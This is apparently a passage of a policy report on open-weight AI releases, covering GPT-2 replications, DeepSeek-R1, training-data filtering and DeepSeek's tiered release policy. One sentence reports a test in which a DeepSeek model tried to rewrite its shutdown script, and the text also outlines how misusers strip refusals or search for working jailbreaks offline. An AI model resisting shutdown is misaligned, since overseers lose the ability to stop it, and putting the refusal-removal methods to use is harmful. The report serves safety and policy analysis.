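Some data can hurt people without anyone training a model on it. A company's customer conversations may include addresses and medical details, and publishing them would help stalkers and identity thieves. The weights are a poor substitute for the data, because a model memorises only part of what it reads and extracting that part takes work. A developer can leave out whole conversations, but it will miss some personal details when filtering trillions of words from web pages. Those pages were already public, so most of the added harm would come from making them easier to search or from preserving pages that their owners have since deleted.

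The case for withholding is stronger for documents that a developer removed for safety. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the Deep Ignorance experiment did something similar with biology texts. Restoring the missing knowledge requires the removed documents or similar ones, so publishing them would lower A. This would mainly help people who can fine-tune a model but lack the expertise to choose the documents themselves.

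Most of the work in building a dataset is often choosing what to include. Zhang and colleagues describe a small reasoning dataset whose makers gathered 59,000 questions and kept 1,000. The 817-example dataset came from a pool of tens of millions of problems. Both datasets are harmless, but a collection of dangerous documents would save someone who wants to misuse a model the same kind of effort.

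A developer could publish its filtered dataset and keep the removed documents private, but if the data came from a public archive of web pages, anyone could find the missing pages by comparing the two. Suppose the archive has 10 billion pages, and the developer removed 6 billion because they were duplicates or badly written and another 10 million because they were dangerous. Only about one in 600 of the missing pages would be dangerous, so the comparison alone wouldn't help much. But if the developer also published its safety filter, someone looking for dangerous material could run the filter on the archive and keep whatever it rejected. The developer would therefore have to withhold the filter too, at least for the most dangerous topics. Outsiders then couldn't easily check whether the filter had removed harmless science, unless the developer let a trusted auditor look.

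Training methods matter to a different sort of misuser. A state agency or a large company may want a model that is better than any public one, which it cannot get by altering released weights. For such a group, B is the relevant cost. If missing details caused two failed runs at $5.6 million each before a successful one, secrecy would raise the computing bill from $5.6 million to $16.8 million. At two months per run, it would also add four months. A rich group could cover the extra expense and wait, so secrecy would delay it but not stop it. A casual user who wants an uncensored chatbot would gain almost nothing from the training methods.

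Only a leading developer has methods that could help anyone build a stronger model than those already available. It could withhold just those methods and publish them once its rivals have caught up. The developers of Apertus 1.5 had little to withhold for this reason, because their models trailed the best open-weight models when they published their recipes.

Safety data can also reveal gaps in a model's safeguards. The examples that teach a model to refuse show which requests its developer thought of, so an attacker could look for a language or topic with few examples and start there. This is of little use to someone who has the weights and can remove the refusals, but it is more useful against a chatbot that runs the official version on a company's servers. The attacker could also download the official weights, try thousands of requests on their own hardware until one worked, and then use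 it on the chatbot. Withholding the safety examples makes this attacker do more testing. It also prevents researchers from finding out why a model refuses innocent requests, as they can with the published examples from Apertus.

For each of these kinds of material, a developer can withhold only the risky part. None of them is a reason to keep an ordinary collection of public web text secret.

### GPT-2

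In 2019 OpenAI withheld a dataset, training code and weights to prevent misuse. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI published a paper, the smallest version of the model and some code for generating text with it. It described withholding the rest as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

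OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its work. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give other people time to discuss the consequences. Over the next nine months it published larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI published | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Weights of the 124-million version | |
| May | Weights of the 355-million version, a sample of the training data and a collection of the models' output | |
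| June | | A student in Munich announced a copy of the largest version |
| August | Weights of the 774-million version | Two students at Brown University published a copy of the largest version and a rebuilt dataset |
| November | Weights of the 1.5-billion version | |

OpenAI kept its dataset, WebText, private but explained that it had chosen pages whose links on Reddit, a discussion site, had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. Two master's students at Brown with no experience of language modelling applied the same rule to a public archive of Reddit posts. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report that OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned the text, and that they tried and failed to contact its researchers about the model. They had to guess, and some guesses were wrong. For example, they dropped every document shorter than 128 word fragments, but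 OpenAI's sample later showed that WebText included documents as short as 40.

The students also lacked OpenAI's training code, so they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group. Most of Grover's settings worked without substantial changes. Their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests they tried. Google provided the cloud computing, which Gokaslan and colleagues valued at about $50,000 for a training run.

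The Munich student, Connor Leahy, had less success. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, according to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), and Google again donated the main computing. He listed several things that he had to guess, including how quickly OpenAI had let the weights change at different points in training. Leahy's *Addendum* gives the perplexity of both models on three standard tests:

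| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and blamed the results on differences in his training setup, which he believed he could easily fix. OpenAI's secrecy probably caused some of those differences. Others came from memory limits or his own choices, such as favouring longer documents. His experience suggests that missing details can cause an inexperienced person's attempt to fail. At the Brown students' price, another attempt would cost $50,000, which is a lot of money for a student but not for a government or a professional disinformation company.

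Voluntary restraint seems to have delayed publication more than secrecy did. Leahy planned to release his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July but changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers. In August, OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a model as large as OpenAI's biggest one. The Brown students published one later that month, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and ten weeks before OpenAI released its own.

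### What OpenAI learned about misuse

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report "minimal evidence of misuse" over those nine months. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and asked security experts what they had seen. Some people discussed using GPT-2 for harm, but they understood little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Nobody appeared to be writing code for spam or phishing.

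This monitoring covered mostly amateurs and people with moderate programming skills, who often discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not see what criminal organisations or states were doing. They said several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but gave no details and did not say whether any of those experiments were harmful.

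GPT-2 was also not very useful to people who wanted to misuse it. They often had to select its best outputs by hand, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version released in August at 6.72, and the largest version, released in November, at 6.91. Someone who already had the August version would therefore have gained little from the November one.

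People could, however, alter the released versions for harmful purposes. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four small collections of extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. Like Kilcher, the researchers supplied their own data and did not need WebText.

The secrecy also hindered defenders. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models, so they published theirs partly to help with detection. OpenAI's results suggest that defenders may not have needed the largest GPT-2's weights for this, since a much smaller model of a different kind detected its output about 95% of the time. Researchers did need examples of that output, which OpenAI published in May.

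### Why GPT-2 cannot settle the question

The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence about whether withholding the data and code reduced misuse, because OpenAI also withheld the weights of the larger models. Between February and August, someone who wanted to misuse the largest model lacked all three. If the secrecy prevented any harm, withholding the weights could account for all of it.

GPT-2 also doesn't allow a clean comparison between publishing the weights alone and publishing everything. When OpenAI published the largest model's weights in November, it had released only a sample of WebText, but anyone could already download the Brown students' dataset, which was good enough to train a similar model. The smallest version was public from February without its data, but there was no equivalent model with published data to compare it with.

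By November, OpenAI acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". Replication has since become much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours on one eight-chip machine, for about 1/74 of what the Brown students' run cost five years earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the price of a model in GPT-2's class at around $20, presumably for one of the smaller versions. Secrecy about a particular model therefore loses value even without leaks, because cheaper computing and better public software keep lowering B.

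### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a better case for measure (b), because DeepSeek published the weights and withheld the data. The model works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, together with several smaller models. It had distilled these from R1 by fine-tuning existing models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family, on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek explained its general method, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had not published those examples or the detailed settings for the later stages of training.

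Outsiders could replace many of the examples DeepSeek had withheld because it had published R1's weights. They gave R1 a maths problem, recorded its reasoning and kept the result if the final answer was right. For programming problems, they could check R1's code by running it. They repeated this until they had a dataset.

Hugging Face began its Open R1 project within a week of the release. After another week, according to its first progress report, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, it could reproduce DeepSeek's reported scores on a maths test. On 10 February, three weeks after the release, it published solutions to 220,000 maths problems and reported that models trained on them matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. On 26 May, 18 weeks after the release, it published a collection of 350,000 examples covering maths, programming and science, along with instructions for using it. Trained on this collection,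 a model with 7 billion weights performed about as well as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size:

| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Other groups got similar results with larger models. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6, while two models of that size trained on open datasets scored 72.7 and 73.0. The test has only 30 problems, so these differences are a small fraction of one problem. There is also reason for some caution about MATH-500 scores, because Zhang and colleagues note that several of the open datasets contained part of that test.

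Outsiders have not rebuilt everything that DeepSeek withheld. Hugging Face also planned to repeat the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to teach R1 to reason, and then to repeat the whole process from a base model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training software rewards the correct ones. Hugging Face has not announced completing either step on the project's news page, although Zhang and colleagues describe other groups that reached comparable results with similar training and fully open data. DeepSeek still has not released the text it used for the earliest stage of training. The OSAI Index, which records how openly developers release their models, lists it as a proprietary dataset of 14.8 trillion fragments in Chinese and English, with no further documentation.

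The replicators skipped pretraining by starting with Qwen models whose weights were already public, so they did not need DeepSeek's most expensive secret, which was how it pretrained its own model. That information would still matter to someone training a new model from scratch, but a misuser who only wanted R1's abilities could have downloaded R1 the day it was released.

Public training data has continued to improve. *OpenThoughts* (2025) released 1.2 million reasoning examples and a 7-billion-weight model, OpenThinker3. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) extended the work to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. On its agent tests, OpenThinker3 averaged 0.6 out of 100 and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.5, while three slightly larger models trained for such tasks averaged between 17 and 26. DeepSeek's secret dataset and its public replacement had both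 produced models that were almost useless as agents, so by June 2026, knowing exactly what was in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have been of limited help to someone who wanted to build a dangerous agent.

### Comparing families of altered models

Llama, a weights-only family, is the most common base for the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found, so people can produce altered models in large numbers without the original data. Llama's lead over fully open models is only weak evidence that publishing data and code does not make misuse much easier, because Llama is also far more popular than any fully open family.

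A fair comparison would use the number of altered versions per download rather than the total. As an invented example, suppose a weights-only family has 100 million downloads and 2,000 altered versions, while a fully open family has 1 million downloads and 30 altered versions. The weights-only family has about 67 times as many altered versions, but only 20 per million downloads, compared with 30 for the fully open family.

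People also prefer to alter more capable models, so researchers would need to compare models of similar size and ability, released at about the same time. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B are similar in size, but in the Apertus developers' tests the official OLMo complied with far more harmful requests than the official Qwen. Someone who wants a compliant model has less reason to alter OLMo, so a low number of altered OLMo models might only mean that the original refuses less. Researchers would also have to measure harmful use of the official versions.

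No published study appears to have made this comparison with all three corrections. Without one, Llama's predominance is evidence that withholding data doesn't prevent alteration, but it can't show whether publishing the data would have led to more.

### No direct measurement

There also appears to be no study that isolates the effect of withholding data and code by any other method. This lack of studies doesn't show that withholding has no effect. The cost model gives good reason to expect little effect on people who only want to remove refusals, and the rebuilding of R1's examples shows that some withheld data can be recreated quickly, but neither measures misuse.

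A small effect would be hard to detect even with good data. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new uncensored models in March 2025. If people published such models independently of one another, the monthly total would vary by about 30 (the square root of 872) through chance alone. The real variation is probably greater, because some accounts publish many models at once. If publishing one developer's dataset led to 20 more uncensored models a month, the increase would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

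A developer could run a better test by training two similar models, publishing the weights of both, and choosing at random which one's data and code to publish as well. Researchers could then compare how often people altered each model and what they used the altered versions for. A single pair would give only a rough answer, so several developers would need to take part. They would also have to leave dangerous material out of the published datasets, so the test would cover only ordinary training data.

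Such a test would also miss a well-funded group that privately used the published code to train a stronger model of its own. That group would have no reason to upload anything to Hugging Face, and it is one of the few misusers for whom B is the cost that matters.

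## Whether safeguards set before release survive it

Neither measure (a) nor (b) does much to stop someone determined to misuse weights they already have. People who take a fourth position therefore argue that a developer's real control comes earlier, when it alone decides what to put into the weights and whether to publish them. If a model never learned the details of something dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal them. Strangers can't alter weights that stay on the developer's servers.

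Both decisions depend on knowing what a model can do, so supporters of this position care more about how well a developer tests a model than about whether a release is official.

### Official releases without published tests

DeepSeek released its model V3.2 in December 2025 with open weights and results close to those of the leading American models. Transformer's article *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card, the document describing the model, did not mention any safety evaluations. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested it without publishing the results.

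DeepSeek seems to have done some private testing. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company had evaluated its models internally for the most serious dangers. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce such findings. Businesses therefore can't use them when choosing a model.

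In September 2025, Nature published DeepSeek's safety findings on V3 and R1, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). By then, V3 had been available to download for about nine months and R1 for about eight. The findings could still help researchers, but they came too late for any company that had put R1 into service in February.

Other Chinese developers also publish few safety results. A Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them. This figure is second-hand, and it may exaggerate the problem because a developer can publish many sizes of one model and test only the main one.

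Some companies outside China also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral AI, which came last. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded whole companies, so a failing grade doesn't prove that a particular release went untested. But Mistral's grade fits Messenger's finding that one of the company's official models refused very little.

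### Which safeguards last

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has assessed the safeguards available to developers of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* covers measures built into the weights, tools published alongside them, and decisions about who gets access. They differ a great deal in what remains of them once someone has downloaded the model:

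| Safeguard | What happens after the download |
|---|---|
| Keeping harmful topics out of the training data | The gaps in the model's knowledge remain, and filling them takes more work than removing refusals |
| Fine-tuning the model to resist tampering | People can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples |
| Publishing content filters with the model | Anyone can switch them off, but they still protect people who leave them on |
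| Marking the weights so that others can trace them | People can get round the marks with some effort |
| Halting downloads of a harmful model | Existing copies remain, but new ones spread more slowly |
| Not publishing the weights | The public has no copy to alter |

The Institute's researchers said two of the most important techniques were choosing training data carefully to reduce the danger and running full-access audits to measure it. In an ordinary audit, testers send requests to a model and read its answers. In a full-access audit, they also get the weights, so they can change the model as a misuser would and see what it can then do.

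The Institute describes its ratings as the best guesses of its technical staff. Some of its staff also worked on the main study in favour of filtering training data, so its support for filtering is not independent of that study.

### Opening a model in stages

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the circumstances of the release. They want developers to share more capable models under suitable conditions and restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. They object to treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has shown how to do it safely.

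Thinking Machines is an American company that has published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests releasing models in stages. Defenders would first get early access to a hosted model so they could find weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before the developer considered publishing the weights. At every step, the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

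Hosted fine-tuning, the most unusual of these stages, lets customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers can do more harm this way than by chatting with the model, but the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning.

The value of a staged release depends on whether the developer would ever stop partway. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and had published every version within nine months. Thinking Machines doesn't regard open weights as the automatic last stage, but it hasn't yet said what evidence should move a model to the next stage or hold it back. It says it will publish stop conditions later. Without them, a staged release gives defenders extra time but doesn't guarantee that a dangerous model stays on the developer's servers.

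### Deep Ignorance

The best evidence that a safeguard can survive alteration comes from an experiment with small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the data before training to see whether the resulting models would be harder to misuse.

Their filter first searched the training data for specialist terms taken from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the documents in the main collection contained fewer than two of these terms, and the filter kept them without further checks. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain dangerous material. The filter discarded those that scored above a set limit.

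O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion fragments of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data. They trained another on data put through a strong filter, which skipped the second step and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. For a third, they applied the strong filter to the main collection and the full two-step filter to the smaller collection used at the end of training.

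They compared the filtered models with models given one of two safeguards after training. The first, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic. The second combines circuit breaking with training to withstand deliberate changes to the model's internal numbers.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50%. The filtered models knew much less about these topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the test measures related knowledge, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

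They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on relevant text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen training steps, and existing methods consistently failed within several hundred. The filtered models still substantially resisted the fine-tuning after 10,000 steps and 300 million fragments of text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

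The attack was large compared with earlier tests but still cheap. By the European Commission's approximation for training computation, it took

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A data-centre chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would get through the experiment's 300 million fragments in about nine hours, for less than $20 at $2 per chip-hour. The experiment stopped there, but a misuser could afford the computing to go much further. Suitable text would probably be harder to get. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand the quick, cheap alterations that remove refusals, but not that it would withstand a patient group with plenty of suitable text.

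Filtering was also cheap for the developers. It took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or roughly $5,800 at the same price. The second step used under 1% of the computation that went into training.

### Larger models and other skills

O'Brien and colleagues did not try to match the best models of the same size as theirs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights, and a more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed. Thinking Machines raises this possibility and treats filtering as an open research question. Two pieces of evidence extend somewhat beyond the small models. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, and Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself.

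Moonshot's result is less encouraging, since the released model still scored about 90% as high as the unrestricted version on a hard cybersecurity test. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because the two developers filtered for different things. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a model can learn only from text that reports them. Finding a flaw in software depends more on general programming skill, which developers won't remove because customers want it. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with reduced abilities for cyberattacks, so researchers may soon have more cases to compare.

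Filtering does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge, such as fraudulent bank letters, which any model that can write a polite letter can produce. Most of the adult role-play that Lin and colleagues found among uncensored models also requires no special knowledge. Misusers in these cases need a fluent model that doesn't refuse, and filtering out dangerous biology makes a model neither less fluent nor more likely to refuse.

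### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering keeps a model from learning certain dangerous information, but the model can still read and reason about that information if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped here and worked well alongside filtering. But none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

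Because of this weakness, filtering should hinder novices more than experts, though the experiment did not test this with people. An expert who already has the right papers loses little when a model hasn't memorised them. A novice may not know which papers to look for, or may not recognise a mistake in one.

Another objection is that filtering may remove useful knowledge too. The strong filter discarded 9.36% of the documents in the smaller collection, while the two-step filter discarded 4.96%. In other words, the second step approved almost half of the documents that the strong filter would have thrown away:

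(9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36 ≈ 47%

Some of the removed documents could be useful to a student of infectious diseases, and a test of unrelated abilities would not reveal that loss. Developers can reduce the loss by using the more precise filter, but this risks letting through more of the dangerous material.

These two objections partly offset each other. If a model can use papers it wasn't trained on, a vaccine researcher can also give it the papers the filter removed. This is less convenient than using a model already trained on the subject, but the researcher knows what to look for. A developer could also keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted biologists.

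### Testing a model at its worst

A developer has to check that any filtering it relies on worked, and decide whether its model is safe to publish. The official version's refusal rate is a poor basis for that decision, because someone who wants to misuse the model can remove the refusals. In worst-case testing, the developer removes the safeguards itself and measures what the model can then do.

OpenAI used a demanding version of this test in 2025, before releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals and also trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The trained version still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It might have slightly increased what open-weight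 models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance their most dangerous abilities. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The result of a worst-case test depends on the skill of the people who run it. If OpenAI's own specialists couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous with a large budget, a hobbyist in 2025 was unlikely to manage it. But released weights are permanent and techniques for improving models keep advancing, so someone in 2028 might be able to make the same weights more capable. The developer needs to leave a safety margin for this, and nobody knows how large it should be.

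Thinking Machines ran a milder test on its two Inkling models. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, then measured their abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. These versions offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company also gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The Apertus developers ran a similar test before release.

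Testing a model with its refusals removed shows what it can already do. Training it for a dangerous task, as OpenAI did, also shows how quickly it could learn more. The second test costs more, but it is closer to what a capable misuser would try, and it would show whether fine-tuning undoes a filter's effect.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, a year after Transformer's criticism, DeepSeek published a 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. In July, according to Russian accounts quoted in Аргументы и факты's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that even its most powerful models would be open. The policy makes that promise conditional, though DeepSeek hasn't closed any particular model and remains committed to open weights in general.

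DeepSeek will now approve hosted access and open weights separately, so it might offer a model on its website and never publish the weights. As translated in Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company says the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

To set the conditions, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It makes the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and ITHome describe three levels:

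| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

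A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If an L3 model comes too close, DeepSeek can delay the release, replace the model with another version or limit some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

DeepSeek compares each risk area separately. So a model would be L3 if it beat every closed model at finding software flaws, even if it trailed the best open-weight model in general knowledge.

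DeepSeek also tests candidates for open release with its own service's filters switched off, since those filters don't come with the weights. According to ChinaTechNews, about a week before the policy appeared, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. Testing only the hosted version would have underestimated the problem by a factor of more than three.

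Switching off only the service filters is a weaker test than those used for gpt-oss and Inkling. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Exame describe a test without service-level protections, which leaves the model's own refusals in place. A model could pass because it refuses, then do much better on the same dangerous tasks after someone alters it for ten minutes. To rule this out, DeepSeek would have to remove the refusals too, and preferably train the model for those tasks.

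### When the baseline keeps moving

Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both judge a new model partly by what is already public. Their rule extends the OLMo developers' substitution argument from licences to releases. It is reasonable for a single release, but the result can be quite different when everyone follows it.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of dangerous cyber skills, and five developers in turn publish models that each score 4 points more than the last. Each developer can fairly claim to have added little, but together they have raised the best open-weight score to 80. A developer that had raised it from 60 to 80 in one release would have faced much harder questions.

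DeepSeek's rule partly avoids this problem. A model that equals the best open one is already L2, so even a small improvement leads to a red-line analysis. But the rule's requirements depend on what other companies do. If the best open model scores 75, a DeepSeek model that scores 78 is L2. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 80, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis, although its abilities haven't changed. The least cautious developer can therefore lower the requirements for everyone who uses such a rule.

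A model at the top level, L3, can also drop to L2 once the leading closed models overtake it, and DeepSeek then no longer has to document a safety margin before publishing the weights. But a better closed model, such as one from Anthropic, doesn't make the downloadable model less dangerous.

A model scoring 78 often adds little risk when one scoring 80 is already public, as DeepSeek could argue, but a slightly weaker model may be easier to misuse if it is small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines took this into account for Inkling by asking whether the model's accessibility, or its ability to handle images and sound, made harmful uses easier. It also argues that a release can become safer with time if defenders repair their systems. Such repairs are a good reason to relax a restriction, and a much better one than a rival model's higher score, which doesn't show that any defender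 is better prepared.

A fixed limit would solve much of this. DeepSeek already has red lines and could check every candidate against them, including L1 models. But the red lines are fairly loose. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion still at an early stage. A fixed limit would also hold back the careful developer while a rival published a more dangerous model, unless the rival accepted the same limit.

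### Who checks the developer

DeepSeek decides which level a model belongs to, runs the tests and judges the margin. Its internal checks include an ethics committee of at least seven members and a requirement that the people who evaluate a model work independently of those who manage its release. Future model cards must also state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the model. DeepSeek gave users no such statement with V3.2.

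DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. ChinaTechNews suggests that foreign organisations may still have to test the weights themselves. They can do that only once the weights are public, which is too late for a serious finding to prevent the release.

DeepSeek's commercial interests could also influence its decision to release or withhold a model's weights, in either direction. Open weights made the company popular, so it has a reason to judge a model safe enough to publish. If it withholds the weights, customers who want its best model must pay for hosted access, so it also has a reason to judge the model dangerous. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell whether safety or business explains it.

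Giving outsiders early access would help, as long as they are free to publish what they find. The four organisations that tested Inkling could look for dangers while Thinking Machines could still change its plans, although the company chose them and summarised their results. The full-access audits that the UK AI Security Institute recommends would go further, because auditors could alter the weights and try to defeat the safeguards before release.
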